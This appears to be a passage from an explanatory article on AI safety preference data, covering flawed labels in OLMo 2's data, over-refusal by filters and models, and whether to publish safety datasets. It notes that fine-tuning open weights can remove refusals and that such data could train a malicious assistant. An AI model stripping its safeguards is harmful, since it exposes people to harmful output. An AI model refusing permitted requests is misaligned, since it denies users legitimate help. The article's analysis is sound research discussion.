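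With only the final weights, researchers could have found that the model complied with harmful requests, but not whether the cause was pretraining, instruction tuning or DPO, let alone which individual pairs were responsible. The private data behind other models may contain similar mistakes, but only the developers can look for them, so the Dolci results don't show that open data is unusually bad.

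However, sharing data also spreads its faults. Other projects have reused Dolci's recipe, and models trained on it may have learned the same behaviour. Goodfire tested its repairs on its own training runs, and neither company mentions a corrected public version of Dolci in its account. Publicly identifying a fault helps other projects only if someone also publishes a correction and they adopt it.

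### Are open models less safe?

Fully open recipes have done well against Meta's open-weight models on automatic safety tests. The best Tülu 2 model tied with Llama 2 Chat, and Tülu 3 beat Llama 3.1 Instruct at the two smaller sizes and matched it at the largest. A project evidently doesn't need private human preference data to get a good safety score.

This is consistent with Goodfire's findings. Tülu 3's preference training may have removed some of the caution the model had learned from instruction tuning and still left it ahead of Meta's. Ai2's researchers ran both comparisons themselves, and a model that does well on standard tests can still fail in other languages or longer conversations.

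Comparisons with closed models are harder to interpret because testers usually reach a closed model through a company's service. The company can add hidden instructions, check requests before they reach the model and block answers before the user sees them. An open-weight model run alone has none of these safeguards, so a difference in harmful answers may reflect their absence more than the training data. To measure the effect of the data, researchers would need to test both models without safeguards or with the same ones.

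Public safety data can help to build those filters. Ji and colleagues trained one on PKU-SafeRLHF that caught 94% of unsafe answers in their test, compared with 87% for Meta's Llama Guard 2. It also wrongly flagged 7.65% of safe ones, which would be a nuisance in a busy product. Suppose 1% of 100,000 answers are unsafe. The filter would catch 940 of the 1,000 unsafe answers but also flag about 7,570 safe ones, so the share of flagged answers that were really unsafe would be

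$$\frac{940}{940 + 7{,}570} \approx 11\%.$$

The false alarm rate might be lower on everyday conversations, most of which don't resemble harmful requests. But a filter can still cause over-refusal, as a badly trained model can.

Developers also choose how cautious their models should be. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiments, changing only $\lambda$ made models trained on the same preference data refuse more or less often. We therefore can't tell from a permissive model's test scores whether the company that released it lacked good safety data or decided that its users disliked refusals.

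Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, which can weaken or remove its refusals, and no preference dataset, public or private, solves this problem. Ai2 accidentally made its models more compliant when it used preference training to improve them, and a user who adapts a model to a new task could do the same. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor use of its model and change or withdraw it, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies that people have downloaded.

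### Should developers publish safety data?

The most obvious argument against publishing safety preference data is that people could misuse it. A dataset that identifies the safer of two answers also identifies the more harmful one, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use theirs to train a malicious assistant. They condemned such use but still published the dataset.

The danger added by a data release depends on its content. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain answers from models that are weak by current standards, and people can already download models with few restrictions. Ji and colleagues used one to write some of the prompts for PKU-SafeRLHF. An insult or a vague description of a crime from such a model gives a criminal very little help. Correct technical instructions for causing mass harm, written by an expert or a leading model, would be more dangerous to release.

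The material can also hurt the people who read it. PKU-SafeRLHF's categories include sexual content, human trafficking and animal abuse, and its 28 workers judged such material full time. They earned about $8 to $9 an hour, more than twice Beijing's minimum wage, but good pay doesn't make the work less disturbing. Publishing the data exposes more readers to this material, but keeping it private doesn't help the workers who have already read it, and each new project may then have to pay other people to go through similar material.

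Privacy is another concern. One of the OLMo 2 pairs that Goodfire flagged contained a degrading request about a real athlete. Goodfire printed short summaries of the worst examples and linked to the original entries, so other researchers could check its work without every reader having to see the text.

Developers have some options between full release and secrecy. They could publish a reward model trained on the data, but reward models don't always work well with a different model family, and outsiders couldn't check the labels for mistakes. They could remove the harmful answers and keep the refusals, but DPO needs both answers in each comparison. A more promising compromise would be to sort the data by severity, using labels like those in PKU-SafeRLHF, then release the minor and moderate cases openly and limit the severe ones to approved researchers. Someone would have to pay for the review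 and decide who qualifies.

The case for releasing most safety comparisons is stronger than the case for withholding them. Outside researchers found the useless refusals in HH-RLHF and the reversed labels in OLMo 2's data because they could read the examples, and projects that can't afford annotation have few other sources of data. Developers should withhold comparisons that contain dangerous technical detail or private information. Harmless requests that look dangerous carry almost none of these risks, so developers could publish many more of them now, and in many more languages.
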